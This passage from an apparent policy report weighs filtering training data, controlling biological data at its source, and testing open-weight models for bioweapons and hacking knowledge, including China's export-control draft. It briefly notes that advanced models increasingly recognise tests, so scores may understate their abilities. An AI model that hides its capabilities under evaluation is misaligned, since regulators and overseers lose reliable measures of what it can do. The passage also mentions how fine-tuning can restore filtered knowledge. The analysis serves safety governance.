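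Developers could also start from data that others have already filtered. O'Brien and colleagues released their data and models, and several other groups have published the programs they used to clean open datasets. If the makers of a popular public dataset removed weapons biology from it, everyone who trained on it would be using filtered text. But the largest developers, whose models would be most useful to a skilled attacker, collect much of their own data. A shared filter would also have to work in many languages, since a list of English terms would miss the same facts written in Chinese.

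#### When the filter itself is hazardous

A shared filter can help an attacker find the material it was built to remove. If a team publishes a filtered version of a public dataset, anyone can compare the two versions and collect the removed documents. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 35 million of 410 million documents, so an attacker would have about one-twelfth as many to search. Most of those would still be harmless biology. A published classifier would be more useful to the attacker, because it could rank the documents by how dangerous they seem.

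The general categories and the more ordinary search terms can be public without much risk. The classifier and the removed documents need more protection. A trusted organisation could lend the classifier to developers it has checked, or run it for them. But outside scientists could not examine a secret filter to see how much of their field it removes, and one leak would make the secrecy pointless.

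### Restricting the data at its source

Filtering a model's training data achieves less if an attacker can easily obtain the removed data and train the model on it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling some of that data before any AI developer gets it. The paper sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what an AI model could learn from it.

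| Level | What a model could learn | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or escape detection | Checks on the user's identity |
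| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or evade immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than known strains | Screening in advance and the strictest security |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained on it would have to stay on that computer, so nobody could publish the model. Data owners could also plant decoys, such as a realistic record of a protein that could not exist, and investigate anyone who used them.

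Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the US Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. A scientist would classify an experiment's data before collecting it, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as those with government grants, and scientists could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues chose these features because earlier American rules often bound only grant recipients and left non-experts to apply vague standards.

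There is some evidence that the data matters. Evo 2's developers left human viruses out of its training data, and it did badly at predicting their fitness. When researchers fine-tuned it on human-infecting viruses, its predictions improved for others it had not seen, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This supports controlling such data, but the proposal's main limitation is that it covers only newly created data, and the researchers could obtain the sequences they needed.

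It also suits specialised biological models better than chatbots. A chatbot learns about pathogens largely from papers and web pages, while most of the proposed controls apply to sequences and laboratory measurements. Even for biological models, the levels rest on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revision if such prediction works more generally.

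Many scientists support the idea, but their support is less specific than some coverage implies. Axios reported in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, those researchers endorsed data controls in general, and the five levels are a proposal for how to design them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the endorsement as an appeal to prevent misuse.

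Another option is to leave the data open and control access to the finished tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes checking who users are and basing their access on how risky a tool is. But this requires someone to control access, so it can't restrict the use of a model whose weights are already public.

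### Testing the model instead of the method

A government could also ignore the training data and test what the model can do. Dario Amodei proposed roughly this in his reply to the industry letter on open weights. A developer could pass the test by filtering, by using a better method invented later, or by having a model that was never good at the dangerous task.

Testing the model itself avoids several weaknesses of a filtering rule. The regulator doesn't need to publish a list of forbidden material. If hazardous knowledge returned through distillation, or the model worked it out from harmless facts, a good test would detect it, whereas an inspection of the training data might find nothing wrong.

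Testing an open-weight model properly is demanding because the regulator has to judge every version people could make from it. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to the weights so they can fine-tune and edit the model as an attacker would. They also want developers to retest after any important change, such as new training data or new tools. They warn that advanced models increasingly recognise tests, so a low score may understate what a model can do.

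A developer may also have paid to train its model before learning that it fails the test. It would then have a strong incentive to dispute the result or try a quick repair such as unlearning. The regulator would have to test the repaired model against fine-tuning too, or the developer could pass with a safeguard that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning would remove.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, before its release, showing that outsiders can do so. But they had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing it. A mandatory scheme would need a pass mark, and the choice between a fixed baseline and one that rises with rivals' releases would matter as much as it does in company rules.

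### What China has done

China matters most to any industry-wide rule because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Its government has recommended filtering training data and, separately, proposed export controls on AI. Neither is a binding filtering rule.

#### The 2025 safety framework

Two organisations under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, released AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, with contributions from companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that the framework calls on developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. This is close to the rule supporters of filtering want.

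But the framework is not binding. It also warns that terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through models that retrieve documents, a danger that filtering the training data doesn't remove. It acknowledges that criminals could retrain open-weight models for malicious purposes. In response, it proposes better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

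A year later, the filters Moonshot and Tencent announced covered hacking, which is not on the list of subjects Sheehan and Singer quote. The companies may also have removed weapons data without saying so, but there is little public sign that the recommendation changed what they did.

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that an official at China's main economic planning agency said in November 2026 that it intended to build security measures into AI development. Such a standard could require filtering, but Ding and Anderson do not say it will.

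#### The export-control draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, companies would be banned from exporting six of the AI technologies and would need a licence to export the other 17.

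One entry covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and design. A model falls under it if it meets any of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs)
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects when exported

According to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the last two conditions apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. The Beijing firm says a separate entry covers such data, as does the law firm Akin in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Their reading is more likely to be right because both go through the draft entry by entry.

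ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, checked which models would qualify. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the computing threshold, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four of the models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters, as does Moonshot's later K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion. No Z.ai model was that large, so GLM-5.3, then the strongest downloadable model for hacking, would not have met the size condition.

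The ranking condition could cover almost any prominent model. The draft names no ranking organisation, and the measures it lists include how much people use a model, how efficiently the developer trained it, and how safe it is. A developer could therefore need an export licence because its filter helped its model into a top-ten safety ranking.

#### Malware, software flaws and public models

The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code or alters it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI technology that helps find vulnerabilities would instead need a licence if it meets specified benchmarks. A commerce ministry spokesperson told the state-run newspaper Global Times that attack technology could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if malicious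 groups acquired it.

It isn't clear whether a general model such as K3.1 Pro would count as malicious-code technology just because it can write exploits. The Beijing firm suggests the answer may depend partly on whether a system is mainly intended for sensitive uses. This uncertainty gives companies a reason to reduce their models' attack skills, but the draft doesn't require them to remove anything from the training data.

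The draft also exempts AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or published papers. For restricted technologies, the ministry promises automatic licences in cases involving open-source development, which would let companies export once they have registered. Shivam reports that Alex Colville of ASPI told the South China Morning Post it was unclear how this would work in practice.

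If the government adopts the draft as written, a Chinese developer could probably register a large new model and publish its weights without filtering anything. Once the weights were public, the exemption would apply. This makes sense for an export rule, but the draft would do little to keep hazardous knowledge out of open-weight models. It might even encourage publication, because a company that keeps its weights private would need a licence to install the model on servers abroad, though not to offer it to foreign customers through a website or app.

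The draft does contain one limit on the contents of training data. A model trained on "important data" would need a licence unless that data made up at most 0.1% of the total and the developer met other conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing it. Data that anyone can lawfully obtain doesn't count. A similar allowance would be much too loose for hazardous knowledge. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion the model was trained on, and restored some of what the filter had removed.

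Its biomedical section is stricter and would ban the export of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to give them new abilities, and for repeatedly growing them so that they adapt. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes the public-domain exemption as applying to the AI entries. These bans could support controls on biological data at its source, but they cover techniques, so they would not by themselves stop a scientist from publishing measurements.

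#### After the consultation

The government accepted comments until 15 November. On 17 November, the Beijing firm still described the additions as a draft, and on 20 November Akin called their scope unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also called them proposed in an article dated 3 December, though its wording suggests the firm may have written it before the consultation closed. The government does not appear to have published a final version by then.

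One part, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including under deals already in progress. Registration covers sales, licences to foreign users and foreign takeovers. ChinaTalk notes that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-weight releases. If so, the government would have a record of which models companies publish and could use it to decide what to restrict.

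### The dialogue between the United States and China

An international rule would probably need both the US and Chinese governments, and they have begun to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). They had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

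President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

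None of these accounts mentions filtering, training data or limits on open-weight models. An exchange of testing methods could still help, because two governments that measure hacking ability the same way could later agree on a limit. But at the Asia-Pacific summit on the same day, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A binding agreement on filtering therefore looks unlikely soon. Separate national rules, with some shared tests, seem more achievable.

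### Checking training data that outsiders can't see

To check whether a developer filtered its data, a regulator can start by removing any refusals and testing whether the model does worse on questions about dangerous pathogens than on general biology. Such a gap can have causes other than filtering, as can Kimi K3's weakness at exploits, and a filtered model might still guess well.

False accusations matter more when most developers comply. Suppose 4 of 20 developers secretly don't filter, and a test catches 3 of them but wrongly accuses 2 of the 16 that do. Then 2 of the 5 accused developers are innocent, which is too many for a regulator to impose heavy penalties without further evidence.

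How quickly a model relearns the material might provide that evidence, since suppressed knowledge tended to return faster than filtered knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. But Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models also caught up quickly, so quick relearning doesn't prove that a developer cheated.

Comparing the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one is more reliable but requires a second training run. A regulator could accept a pair of small models, trained on samples of the same data with and without the filter. This would show that the filter works at that size, but not that the developer used it on the large model it released.

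Somebody has to inspect the training data to check that a developer has filtered it. An auditor could do this without exposing trade secrets by drawing on the trusted research environments that Bloomfield and colleagues describe. The auditor could run an agreed classifier over the data on the developer's servers and take away only the number of documents it flagged. A dishonest developer might present a clean dataset and train on another one. To guard against this, the auditor could pick a saved copy of the model from partway through training, repeat a short stretch of training with the declared data and check that the weights change in nearly the same way as they did in the original run.

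Inspecting companies' filtering would require far more access than they now give outsiders. Moonshot is unlikely to admit American auditors, or OpenAI Chinese ones, so each government would probably have to inspect its own companies and persuade the other to trust the results. Tests on published weights avoid this problem because anyone can repeat them.

### Holdouts and old models

Even if every developer obeyed the rule, it would have no effect at first, because attackers would still have the unfiltered models they had already downloaded. The benefit would come later, when developers would otherwise have released more capable unfiltered models.

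Suppose the best downloadable model scores 80 on the invented scale when the rule begins, and that without the rule the best score would rise by one point a month. The last column shows what happens if one developer, six months behind the leader, keeps releasing unfiltered models.

| Months after the rule begins | Best score without the rule | Everyone filters | One developer doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
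| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 6 | 86 | 80 | 80 |
| 12 | 92 | 80 | 86 |
| 18 | 98 | 80 | 92 |

If every developer filters well enough to keep new models below 80, the benefit keeps growing and reaches 18 points after a year and a half. If one developer doesn't, the benefit never exceeds 6 points. The rule then provides a permanent six-month delay, which may be worth having in computer security but is much less than its supporters would hope for.

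The holdout might fall further behind if it relied on other companies' models for training data, since those models would now contain less hazardous knowledge. It might also catch up, because security customers who want an unfiltered model would have no other supplier. The temptation to win those customers is what turned the assurance game between developers into a prisoner's dilemma. Governments could reduce that temptation by fining holdouts or barring them from large markets, but a developer that gives its weights away and earns most of its money at home would have less to lose.

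Announcing a filtering rule before it takes effect could lead companies to rush out unfiltered models. ChinaTalk describes the same incentive in export controls, where the exemption for public technology encourages Chinese companies to release large models before the controls become final. If one company published an unfiltered model scoring 84 before the filtering rule began, the score in the third column would stay at 84 instead of 80, and no later law could lower it. A regulator could avoid this by applying the rule from the day it is proposed, as China did with registration.

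### The case against a common rule

Scientists who study dangerous diseases would bear much of the burden of a filtering rule. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay otherwise favorable to the Biosecurity Data Levels, considers how they would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak. That addresses part of the concern, but vaccine developers in 2020 also relied on earlier research into related coronaviruses, which this exemption would not necessarily have covered.

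Approved scientists would still get access in principle, but experience with human genetic data in the United States is discouraging. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to consider a request, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions with little chance of appeal. Guaranteed deadlines would help only if the government employed enough reviewers to meet them.

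A rule could also strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. Running a filter is cheap, but audits, lawyers and training matching unfiltered models for comparison are not. A company with billions in revenue can absorb those costs far more easily than a university group. Limiting the rule to very capable models would spare most small developers. Small laboratories would be harder to exempt from controls on biological data, since a modest experiment can produce hazardous results. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want public money to build the secure computers these laboratories would need.

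Poorer countries have a related complaint. If developers removed specialist biology from public models and offered it only to accredited users, a scientist at a famous American university would probably get it sooner than one at a provincial hospital in Africa, who may need it more. The Daily Jagran reports that Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". China's companies benefit from that argument, but it is still a fair objection to a rule written mainly by rich countries. The objection is weaker if the rule removes only a narrow band of weapons-related material, which few doctors use.

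A government with the power to decide what models may learn could also add topics to the filter list for its own purposes. Sheehan and Singer write that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI regulations so far. A filter that finds documents on virus engineering can be retrained to find documents on a banned political movement, and the same auditors could check for both. Testing models for dangerous abilities carries less of this risk than inspecting training data, because the government has to name the harm it is testing for and doesn't get to approve what goes into the training data.
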